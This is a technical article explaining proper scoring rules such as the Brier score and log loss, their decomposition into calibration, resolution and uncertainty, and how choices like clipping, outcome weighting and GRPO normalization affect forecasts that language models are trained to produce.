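# When a training score for probability forecasts can also measure surprise, skill or difficulty

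## Probability forecasts, scores and the two jobs a score can do

A probability forecast is a probability that someone gives to an event before anyone knows whether it will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 0.2 probability that a bill passes by June. The outcome is coded 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. One wet or dry day does not make a forecast of 0.7 right or wrong, so judging it takes a rule that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number, called a score. Such scores began in meteorology as summaries of how well forecasters had done. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), economists also use them to draw out people's beliefs, and statisticians use them to fit models. In machine learning, a score that training tries to minimize is usually called a loss.

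The same score often serves more than one of these purposes. Developers now train language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to forecast events by scoring the probabilities they produce, and then publish the score as a test result. *AlphaBet* (2026) presents one such training method and describes this family of scores as "providing both an evaluation criterion and a training signal". *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports training versions of a model on different scores, including the Brier score and log loss, and then testing them with those two scores on 965 held-out questions. This double use is convenient, but a score that is safe to train on can still be a poor measure of what people want to learn from it.

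### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *y* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −ln *p* if the event occurred and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. It is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Lower is better on both scores, and a forecaster who gives probability 1 to what happens gets 0. Some statisticians reverse the sign and maximise the score instead, which is equivalent.

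If a forecast gives an 80% chance of rain and it rains, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the log loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. If it doesn't rain, the Brier score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and the log loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.609. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693 whether or not it rains.

The Brier score and log loss penalize confident mistakes differently. The Brier score of a yes/no forecast never exceeds 1, while log loss has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.01 to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.980 and a log loss of 4.605, and one who gives it zero gets an infinite log loss. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes exams at the University of Texas at Austin on which students assign a probability to each possible answer and receive a logarithmic score. Students learn on the first day that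 anyone who incurs an infinite penalty must drop the class or take an F. They may choose beforehand a small number to replace any zero they write.

Meteorologists worked on this problem first. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters who, faced with an arbitrary scoring system, either ignored it or started "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they thought would occur. Brier proposed the squared-error score as a remedy. The original version adds up the squared errors for every category, including both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the modern score for a yes/no question. The logarithmic score is nearly as old. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992), which grew out of a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, suggested it as a way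 to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, believe this was the log score's first appearance in connection with weather forecasting, and add that Good even suggested tying the UK Met Office's funding to it. A score is *proper* if reporting their true beliefs gives forecasters the best expected score, judged by those beliefs, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, think that Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy coined the term in 1968, though they trace the idea back at least to Good.

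### Calibration and the base rate

People often judge a forecaster by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the standard illustration, in which a forecaster is calibrated if it snows on 90% of the days when the forecast was a 90% chance of snow, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so one snowy day cannot confirm or refute it.

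Calibration is easy to achieve. The base rate of a set of questions is the share of them on which the event happened. A forecaster who states the base rate every time is calibrated, because the only probability they state matches the overall frequency. Weather forecasters call this a climatological forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as "calibrated by construction". But a forecast of 30% for every day next week doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

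Brier worked through an example with ten actual forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best by saying 0.3 each time, which scores 0.21 on the modern scale. The real forecaster, who varied the probabilities from day to day, scored about 0.095. Nobody knows the base rate of the ten days in advance, but a forecaster who took 0.2 from climate records and repeated it would have scored 0.22, only slightly worse than 0.21.

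A forecaster can know the base rate without being able to tell one case from another. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), a psychologist's review of how to analyse Brier scores, gives the example of a banker and a layperson who each assign the same probability of default to every personal loan. The banker will probably be much nearer the true rate, but neither of them separates the borrowers who will default from those who will not. For that reason Brier warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies is "not sufficient" to show how useful the forecasts are, and that one must also look at how often they approach 0 or 1. An average proper score reflects both, and can be split into parts that show each separately.

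### The two jobs

Gneiting and Raftery distinguish two roles for a score: elicitation, which encourages forecasters to report honestly, and evaluation, which judges the quality of the forecast afterwards. Bickel, following Winkler, separates the same roles by time, with the score serving as an incentive before the outcome and a grade after it.

Training a model on a score is a case of the first job. The procedure runs the model on many questions whose outcomes are already on record, computes the average score, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the average falls. For this to push the model towards honest probabilities, the score needs one property: the honest probability must have the lowest expected score, where "expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes in proportion to how probable they are. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*,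 set this up as a game in which a player quotes a probability distribution, Nature reveals the outcome, and the player pays a penalty that depends on both. The player has to choose the quote before seeing the outcome, so only the expected penalty can guide the choice. Whether the honest quote costs 0.04 or 4,000 makes no difference as long as every other quote costs more on average. (Scale can matter in a real training run, for instance to its stability, but it does not change which answer is best.)

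Measurement requires much more of a score. It treats the realised value, the number that a forecast or set of forecasts actually received, as an amount of something, such as surprise, skill or difficulty. To measure surprise, the score must be higher for more unexpected events and mean the same thing from one event to the next. To measure skill, it must be lower for the better forecaster, even if the two forecasters answered different questions. To measure difficulty, it must be higher for harder questions, no matter who answered them.

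The first property does not guarantee the others. Suppose we add 1 to the Brier score whenever it rains. Forecasters cannot change the weather, so this raises the expected score of every possible forecast by the same amount, and the honest forecast is still the best. Gneiting and Raftery note that any strictly proper score stays strictly proper when we add a term that depends only on the outcome. Training a model on the altered score would therefore reward honest probabilities just as before. But the altered score is useless as a measurement. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 now scores 1.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, so the more likely outcome looks more surprising, and forecasters in wet towns look less skilled than those in dry ones.

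Ordinary scores have a milder form of the same problem, because their values depend on how predictable the events were as well as on what the forecaster did. Yates gives the example of two diagnosticians, each judging a large pool of patients for a disease. Diagnostician A averages a Brier score of 0.13 and B averages 0.23, which makes A look better. But 10% of A's patients had the disease, against 45% of B's. Forecasting the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.09 on A's patients and about 0.248 on B's. A did worse than that and B did better, which reverses the conclusion about their relative skill. Gneiting and Raftery hold that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

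Two scores that give equally good incentives can still grade the same people differently on the same questions. Bickel reports an analysis of five years of midterm tests at Stanford, which instructors had graded with the logarithmic score. Under the quadratic score, a reversed form of the Brier score, about 6% of students on any given question would have received a lower mark than a classmate who had put less probability on the correct answer. On one question the share was over 28%. This happens because, with several possible answers, the quadratic score also depends on how a student spreads the remaining probability over the wrong ones. About 10% of students would also have dropped noticeably in the class ranking. Both rules give students the same reason to be honest, so propriety is not enough to determine which ranking is right. On a yes/no question there is only one wrong answer, so more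 probability on the right answer always means a better score under either rule, but the choice of rule can still change which of two forecasters has the better average.

A single score is even harder to interpret. A forecaster who correctly gave an event a 90% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81 if the event does not happen. So does a forecaster who gave 90% to an event that any informed person would have put at 5%. One cannot tell from the score alone whether the forecaster had bad luck or bad judgement. Bröcker and Smith think it "difficult, if not impossible" to evaluate a single probability forecast usefully, whichever score one uses.

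Researchers disagree about whether measurement needs a proper score. Yates says it does not, because propriety discourages hedging when the score determines a reward, and a researcher who only wants to describe how well some forecasts matched events can use other rules. Bröcker and Smith argue that it does, without appealing to incentives. Under an improper score, they point out, one forecast can rank above another even if the outcomes follow the second one's probabilities. Their argument looks decisive for ranking whole forecasts. Yates's position still holds for narrower descriptive statistics, such as a measure of calibration alone, which nobody should mistake for an overall grade. Propriety is therefore close to a minimum requirement for judging forecasts, but it is far from enough to make a score a measure of surprise, skill or difficulty. Murphy had already raised the possibility of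 using different scoring rules for the two jobs in a 1973 paper on hedging.

### One hundred questions and four forecasters

We can check all of this by arithmetic on a small invented data set of 100 yes/no questions. On 50 of them, the likely half, the event has a 90% chance and happens 45 times. On the other 50, the unlikely half, it has a 10% chance and happens 5 times. The event happens on 50 of the 100 questions, so the base rate is 0.5. Real outcomes would rarely match their probabilities so exactly, but the exact match means luck doesn't affect the averages.

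Four forecasters answer every question, and all except B can tell which half a question belongs to. A states the true chances. B says 0.5 every time, which is the base rate. C and D lean the same way as A, but C is much more confident than A and D is less confident.

| Forecaster | Forecast on the likely half | Forecast on the unlikely half | Average Brier score | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
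| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.130 | 0.441 |

In the likely half, the event happened on 45 of the 50 questions. A's forecast of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01 on each of these, for a total of 0.45. On the 5 questions where the event did not happen, A scores 0.81 each, for a total of 4.05. The sum is 4.5, or 0.090 per question. The unlikely half mirrors the likely half, so its average is the same. For log loss, the 45 questions contribute −ln 0.9 = 0.105 each and the 5 contribute −ln 0.1 = 2.303 each, which averages to 0.325.

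## Choosing a score that rewards honest probabilities

In the example of 100 questions, forecaster A states the true chances and has the best average on both scores, as A would on any strictly proper score. C and D both misstate the chances, and their order depends on which proper score one picks. C is ahead on the Brier score (0.098 against 0.130), while D is ahead on log loss (0.441 against 0.470).

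### Proving that honesty pays

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. Under that belief, the expected score is *q* times the score if the event happens plus 1 − *q* times the score if it does not. A score is proper if, for every *q* from 0 to 1, no report has a lower expected score than *p* = *q*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected score. The condition must hold for every *q* because whoever sets the score does not know what the forecaster believes.

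For the Brier score, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The derivative of the expected score with respect to *p* is −2*q*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *q*)*p*, which simplifies to 2(*p* − *q*). It is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, only when the forecaster reports their true belief, *p* = *q*.

For log loss, the expected score is

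−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

and its slope is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = (*p* − *q*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. The denominator is positive for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, so the same argument applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats complete certainty separately, since the slope does not exist at 0 or 1. A forecaster who is sure the event will happen expects a loss of −ln *p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1.

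Both slopes are *p* − *q* times a positive factor, which is 2 for the Brier score and 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)] for log loss. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) proves that every smooth, strictly proper score for yes/no events has a slope of this form.

Absolute error, |*p* − *y*|, is not proper, though it looks as reasonable as squared error. Its expected value is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*. With a belief of 0.7 this is 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1. The honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while a report of 1 has 0.30. Brehmer and Gneiting give the general result that the best report is always 0 or 1, whichever is nearer the belief. On a yes/no question, absolute error is 1 minus the probability given to what happened, so rewarding forecasters in proportion to that probability has the same defect.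 In the running example, A averages an absolute error of 0.18 and the overconfident C averages 0.108. Someone who answered 1 for the likely half and 0 for the unlikely half would beat both with 0.10.

Buja and colleagues find that a loss of the form |*p* − *y*| raised to a power *r* is proper only when *r* = 2. If *r* = 3, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.60. If *r* = 1.5, the best report is about 0.85.

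Some scores are proper without being strictly proper. Zero–one loss is 1 when the forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.3, and so does reporting any other value above 0.5. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that such a score cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold. A, C and D, for example, all get 0.10. Training on this loss would not push a model to report 0.7 rather than 0.99, so getting honest probabilities from training requires a strictly proper score.

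### Entropy plus divergence

Multiplying out the expected Brier score and collecting terms gives

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first part is the expected score of an honest forecast, so it does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The second part is the extra expected penalty for reporting something else. The same split works for any proper score, and statisticians call the first part the score's entropy and the second its divergence. A score is proper exactly when its divergence is never negative, which *Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses as a test.

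For log loss, the entropy is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which equals −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 expects a Brier score of 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 and a log loss of 0.611 + 0.154 = 0.765.

The split accounts for every number in the table of four forecasters. The true chances are 0.9 and 0.1, which have the same entropy: 0.090 on the Brier score and 0.325 on log loss. A pays that and nothing more. B, C and D pay it too, plus a divergence:

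| Forecaster | Brier divergence | Log loss divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.160 | 0.368 |
| C | 0.008 | 0.144 |
| D | 0.040 | 0.116 |

Even a perfect forecaster therefore gets a score above zero whenever the events are uncertain, and how far above depends on the events.

The construction also runs in reverse, and that gives the general form of a proper score. Take any curve *H* over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends downwards (a concave curve), and draw its tangent line at the reported probability *p*. Let the score be the height of that line at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it does not:

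*S*(*p*, 1) = *H*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*H*′(*p*)
*S*(*p*, 0) = *H*(*p*) − *p* *H*′(*p*)

The expected score for someone who believes *q* is then the height of the same line at *q*. A tangent to a concave curve never passes below the curve, so the expected score is at least *H*(*q*). It equals *H*(*q*) when the report is honest, because the line then touches the curve at *q*. The gap between the line and the curve at *q* is the divergence. If *H* is *p*(1 − *p*), with slope 1 − 2*p*, the recipe gives (1 − *p*)² and *p*², the Brier score. If *H* is Shannon entropy, it gives −ln *p* and −ln(1 − *p*).

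According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, McCarthy published a characterisation of this kind in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery later proved the general result that, leaving aside technical conditions on infinite scores, a score is strictly proper if and only if it comes from a strictly curved function in this way. They write scores as rewards, so their curves bend upwards. There are as many strictly proper scores as such curves, so propriety alone does not determine which one to use.

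The Brier score's divergence is symmetric, so reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 adds as much to the expected loss as reporting 0.7 when it is 0.9, which is 0.04. With log loss, the first error adds 0.154 and the second adds 0.116. Gneiting and Raftery credit Savage with showing that, for yes/no events, only scores with a squared-distance divergence are symmetric in this way.

### A score as a crowd of decision makers

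The threshold form is more helpful for choosing a score because it describes a score by the decisions people make with the forecast. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) uses the example of storm forecasts in a coastal town. A fisherman who risks his boat stays in port if the chance of a storm exceeds 25%. A restaurant owner cuts staff only if the chance exceeds 75%, because business is good when bad weather keeps tourists off the beach. If the forecast is 40%, the fisherman stays in port and the restaurant keeps its full staff.

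A person with threshold *t* loses *t* by acting when the event doesn't happen, 1 − *t* by failing to act when it does, and nothing by making the right decision. Acting has an expected loss of *t*(1 − *q*), and not acting has an expected loss of (1 − *t*)*q*. The two are equal when *q* = *t*, so acting has the lower expected loss when *q* is above *t*. The fisherman, whose threshold is 0.25, loses 0.75 if he sails into a storm and 0.25 if he misses a calm day.

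Suppose a crowd covers every threshold, with weight *w*(*t*) for the people at threshold *t*. Everyone follows the published forecast *p*, and the forecaster's score is the crowd's total weighted loss. If the event happens, people with thresholds above *p* failed to act and each loses 1 − *t*, so the score is the integral of *w*(*t*)(1 − *t*) from *p* to 1. If the event does not happen, people with thresholds below *p* acted needlessly and each loses *t*, so the score is the integral of *w*(*t*)*t* from 0 to *p*.

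A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, because the integral of 2(1 − *t*) from *p* to 1 is (1 − *p*)² and the integral of 2*t* from 0 to *p* is *p*². Weights of 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)] give log loss, because the first integral becomes that of 1/*t* from *p* to 1, which is −ln *p*, and the second becomes that of 1/(1 − *t*) from 0 to *p*, which is −ln(1 − *p*). These weights are the two factors that appeared in the slopes.

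Any score built this way is proper, because an honest forecast leads each person to the decision with the lower expected loss. It is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. Zero–one loss is not strictly proper because all its weight is on a threshold of 0.5. Conversely, Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that essentially every proper score for yes/no events is a weighted sum of this kind.

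This explains why C and D swap places. On the likely half, C gives 0.99 when the true chance is 0.9, so people with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99 act when they should hold back. D gives 0.7, so people with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 hold back when they should act. The errors on the unlikely half mirror these. A wrong decision raises a person's expected loss by the distance between their threshold and 0.9. D misleads people across a range of thresholds more than twice as wide as C's, and it does worse under the Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives a threshold of 0.95 a weight of about 21 and a threshold of 0.8 a weight of about 6, which is enough to make C do worse despite its narrower range. People who insure against rare disasters, or who need near certainty before they act, have reason to prefer the log loss ranking here, while people whose decisions depend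 on moderate probabilities have reason to prefer the Brier ranking.

Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason why weights should be symmetric around 0.5, as they are for both scores. One of their alternatives uses weights of 1/*t*, which suit people who worry more about missed events than false alarms. The loss is −ln *p* + *p* − 1 if the event happens and *p* if it does not. The loss from a false alarm is therefore at most 1, while the loss from a missed event has no upper limit. The honest probability is still the only report that minimises the expected loss.

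The weight on a threshold combines how many people have that threshold with how much they stand to lose, so it depends on how the losses are scaled. In the version above, each person's two possible losses add up to 1. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) instead sets the loss from a miss at 1/*t* and the loss from a false alarm at 1/(1 − *t*). With that scaling, uniform weights produce log loss, and the Brier score comes from weights that peak in the middle. The scores themselves are the same under both scalings, but the weights differ, so uniform weights alone don't show that the Brier score is neutral.

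How much the choice of score matters in training depends on the model. Elliott and colleagues show that if a model can represent the true probabilities, different strictly proper scores lead to the same forecasts given enough data. If the model can't represent them, the score determines where the errors fall and therefore whose decisions suffer. Buja and colleagues likewise expect tailoring the weights to help most when the model is simple and linear, and less when it is flexible.

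### Confident errors

Log loss places infinite total weight near 0 and 1, so its penalty for a confident error is unbounded. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%. The expected Brier score is about 1% higher than if the forecaster had said 1%, while the expected log loss is about 65% higher, rising from 0.056 to 0.092. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends log loss when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. Buja and colleagues are more critical of log loss because a model fitted with it relies heavily on its most extreme estimates, which can make it less accurate at the thresholds people actually use.

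Some companies let users see a language model's answer but not the probability behind it. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate such a model's Brier score or log loss using a setting that tilts the model towards one of two answers. With the right tilt, a single query is enough to tell whether the hidden probability is above a given threshold. The method draws a random threshold for each question, computes the loss of a decision maker at that threshold, and multiplies it by the score's weight. The average over many questions is an unbiased estimate of the score, but the method adds random variation. For the Brier score, the added variance per question is at most 1/3. For log loss, when the event happens, it is 1/*p* − 1 − (ln *p*)², where *p* is the forecast probability. This is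 about 78 for a forecast of 0.01 and grows without limit as the forecast nears zero, so a few confident errors can dominate the log loss estimate.

With three or more possible outcomes, log loss is the only proper score that depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, apart from changes of scale and added constants. In an early paper, Winkler argued that a payoff can both keep an assessor honest and evaluate the assessor only if it is logarithmic. The argument concerns forecasters judged on the same events. It does not make log losses comparable across easy and hard questions, because the entropy part of the loss still varies with the events.

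### Changes that keep a score proper and changes that do not

People seldom use a textbook score unchanged. They rescale it, weight some questions more heavily, or cap it to avoid infinities. The table groups the common changes by how they affect the best probability to report.

| Change | Still proper? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive constant | Yes | Every report's expected score changes in the same proportion |
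| Add a term the forecast cannot affect | Yes | Every report's expected score moves by the same amount |
| Weight questions by positive amounts fixed in advance | Yes | The best report on each question stays where it was |
| Rescale each score non-linearly | Usually not | The forecaster now minimises the average of a different quantity |
| Clip extreme values | Depends on how | A cap on one side of the forecast makes some dishonest reports cheaper |
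| Weight questions by their outcomes | No | The forecaster does best by shifting probability towards the heavier outcome |

The added term may depend on the outcome, like the extra point for rain in the previous section. Question weights may depend on anything known beforehand except the forecast. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use such weights for AI agents that estimate their chance of success at each step of a task. By default they give earlier steps more weight, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in a three-step task. They prove that any positive weights fixed in advance leave the total strictly proper. Adding two strictly proper scores, such as the Brier score and log loss, also gives a strictly proper score.

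A rescaling that looks harmless can stop a score from rewarding honest probabilities. Taking the square root of each question's Brier score, perhaps to put it back on the scale of a probability, turns it into absolute error, and a forecaster who believes 0.7 should then report 1. Squaring each Brier score instead moves the best report to about 0.57. Taking the root of a finished average is milder, since it doesn't change the order of forecasters who answered the same questions. It therefore matters whether scores are rescaled before or after averaging, including for the Brier Index on the public leaderboard ForecastBench.

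Developers usually clip probabilities to avoid infinite log loss. Suppose a developer replaces the probability given to the actual outcome with 0.01 whenever it is lower. Someone who believes an event has a 2% chance expects a loss of 0.098 if they report 2%. If they report zero, their loss is 4.605 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, for an expected loss of only 0.092. With this floor, everyone whose belief is below about 2.7% does best by reporting zero. *AlphaBet* acknowledges that its own log score, which has a floor, is not exactly proper for this reason. The problem disappears on yes/no questions if the developer clips the whole forecast instead, so that a report of zero counts as 0.01 for the event and 0.99 against it. The clipped score is then proper, but not strictly, because it gives no weight to decision thresholds below 0.01 or above 0.99. All reports below 0.01 get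 the same score, as do all reports above 0.99.

Weights that depend on the outcome do the most damage, and they are easy to introduce by accident. If a question counts double when the event happens, a forecaster with belief *q* does best by reporting 2*q*/(1 + *q*) under any strictly proper score. A belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.82, and 0.1 becomes 0.18. Choosing which questions to score after seeing their outcomes works the same way, with weights of 0 and 1. Skill scores, which compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast, have a related flaw because the reference's average also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They add that, as Murphy showed, the gain from hedging on the Brier version becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

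*AlphaBet* shows that a standard training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), can give some outcomes more weight than others. GRPO runs a model several times on the same question and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the others. Subtracting the group's average reward leaves the expected direction of training unchanged, but the usual version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which depends on the outcome. If the forecasts are scattered closely around 0.7, their Brier scores are more than twice as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does, because (1 − *p*)² is flatter than *p*² there. Dividing by the spread therefore gives extra weight to cases where the event happens, and training pulls a model with an honest 0.7 towards roughly 0.85. As the forecasts move up, the imbalance grows and the target rises too. Leaving out the division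 removes this distortion, which *AlphaBet* shows can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes when there are more than two.

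## Splitting an average score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Forecasters A, C and D can all tell the likely half of the 100 questions from the unlikely half, but their average Brier scores differ. A formula Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows why by separating three things: the forecaster's ability to sort the questions, the accuracy of the stated probabilities, and the unpredictability of the events.

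### Murphy's split of the Brier score

Start by grouping the questions according to the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose the forecaster said *p* on every question in a group, and the event happened on a share *f* of them. The group's average Brier score is

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

This is the split into divergence and entropy from the previous section, with the observed frequency *f* in place of the forecaster's belief. The score for the whole set is the average of the group scores, weighted by each group's share of the questions.

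The average of (*p* − *f*)² is the calibration error, which meteorologists call reliability. It is zero if every probability the forecaster stated matches how often the event happened when they stated it.

The average of *f*(1 − *f*), often called the refinement loss, is the score the forecaster would have received by stating *f* instead of *p* in each group. It depends on how the forecaster sorted the questions into groups, but not on the numbers they attached to the groups. If *b* is the base rate, the group frequencies average out to *b*, and so

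average of *f*(1 − *f*) = *b*(1 − *b*) − average of (*f* − *b*)².

Here *b*(1 − *b*) is the uncertainty term, the score of someone who forecasts the base rate every time. The average of (*f* − *b*)² is the resolution, which measures how far the group frequencies spread out from the base rate. Putting everything together,

average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Resolution has a minus sign because lower scores are better.

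Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter derivation than Murphy's. It computes the parts from the average scores of the issued forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts (with each *p* replaced by its *f*), and the constant base rate. The calibration error is the issued score minus the recalibrated score, the resolution is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated score, and the uncertainty is the base rate's score.

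For the running example, the parts are:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.090 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.098 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.130 |

When C forecast 0.99, the event happened 45 times out of 50, a frequency of 0.9. The squared gap between forecast and frequency is 0.09² = 0.0081, and it is the same for the unlikely half, so the calibration term is 0.0081. The two group frequencies, 0.9 and 0.1, are each 0.4 from the base rate of 0.5, so the resolution is 0.4² = 0.16. The uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which makes the score 0.0081 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.0981.

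A, C and D have the same resolution because they sort the questions into the same two groups. They differ only in the probabilities they give each group. Someone who noticed that events C forecasts at 0.99 happen 90% of the time, and those at 0.01 happen 10% of the time, could turn C's forecasts into A's. No one could do this with B's forecasts, because they are the same for every question.

A forecaster with a lower Brier score can still be worse calibrated. In the table, D's score is far better than B's, but B is perfectly calibrated and D has the largest calibration error of the four. Prati and Johari (2026) write in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that proper scores assess calibration and resolution together "rather than calibration alone". A lower score implies better calibration only between forecasters with equal resolution on the same questions, such as A, C and D.

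Resolution in Murphy's sense also ignores direction. A forecaster who reversed the halves, saying 0.1 on the likely half and 0.9 on the unlikely half, would have the same resolution as A, 0.16. Only the calibration error would be worse, at 0.64, for a score of 0.73. This makes sense if one thinks of resolution as information, since anyone who knows that a forecaster is reliably wrong can still learn a lot from the forecasts.

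### When the questions are about different things

Calibration, resolution and uncertainty depend on which outcome counts as "the event", but the average score does not. Suppose we reword every question in the unlikely half so that it asks whether the event will fail to happen. "Yes" is now the right answer on 90 of the 100 questions, so the uncertainty term falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A now says 0.9 on every question, so A's resolution is zero. B still says 0.5 on every question, so B's calibration error rises from 0 to 0.16. The forecasters' knowledge and all four average scores are unchanged.

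This matters a great deal for the mixed question sets that people use to test language models, though not for daily rain forecasts, where the outcome labels always mean the same thing. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, faced the problem in a four-year geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, with questions on elections, the Eurozone crisis and infectious disease. They propose relabelling the outcomes at random many times, computing the split each time and averaging the results. In our example this restores a resolution of about 0.16 for A and a calibration error of about zero for B. However, the uncertainty term for yes/no questions then always comes out close to 0.25, whatever the questions are, so it gives no information about them.

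### The same split for every proper score

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. The proof replaces squared distances with the score's divergence and *b*(1 − *b*) with its entropy. Calibration error is then the average extra loss from stating *p* when the frequency is *f*, and resolution is the average extra loss from stating the base rate when the frequency is *f*. Neither can be negative. DeGroot and Fienberg had found a similar result for yes/no events in the early 1980s, but Bröcker thinks few atmospheric scientists knew about it.

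For log loss, the uncertainty term in the running example is ln 2, or 0.693. A, C and D each have a resolution of 0.368, and B has none. The calibration errors of C and D are the divergences given in the previous section, 0.144 and 0.116. Since C and D have the same resolution and uncertainty, the two scores rank them differently only because they penalise miscalibration differently.

The Brier score and log loss can also rank two perfectly calibrated forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose forecaster E knows the answers to 60 of the 100 questions for certain and says 0.5 on the other 40, half of which turn out yes. E's Brier score is 0.100, slightly worse than A's 0.090, but E's log loss is 0.277, clearly better than A's 0.325. Neither forecaster has any calibration error, so the rankings differ because the two scores measure the information in the forecasts differently.

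Bröcker identifies when such disagreement is impossible. One forecaster is *sufficient* for another if someone who saw only the first's forecasts could imitate the second's, using random draws but no further information about the events. A is sufficient for B, because B always forecasts 0.5. A sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution as the other under every strictly proper score, but can still have a worse total score if its calibration is poor enough. If neither forecaster is sufficient for the other, as with A and E, the ranking can depend on the score.

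Siegert adds that the reference forecast need not be the base rate. In one example, Siegert scores forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009 with an extension of the Brier score to continuous quantities. The forecasts' resolution was 0.079 kelvin relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures, but 0.043 kelvin relative to a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Temperatures had been rising, so part of the apparent resolution came from a trend that a simple forecast could also follow.

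### Information lost before the forecast is made

Resolution measures how much information a set of forecasts contains, but not how much the forecaster had. A model may read a long document about each question and then reduce it to one probability, so questions with quite different chances can end up with the same forecast.

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call the cost of this the grouping loss. They split the refinement loss in two, so that

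average score = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

The irreducible loss is the loss that remains when a model gives the true probability for the information available. The grouping loss is the average divergence between each case's true probability and the frequency *f* of the group the model put it in.

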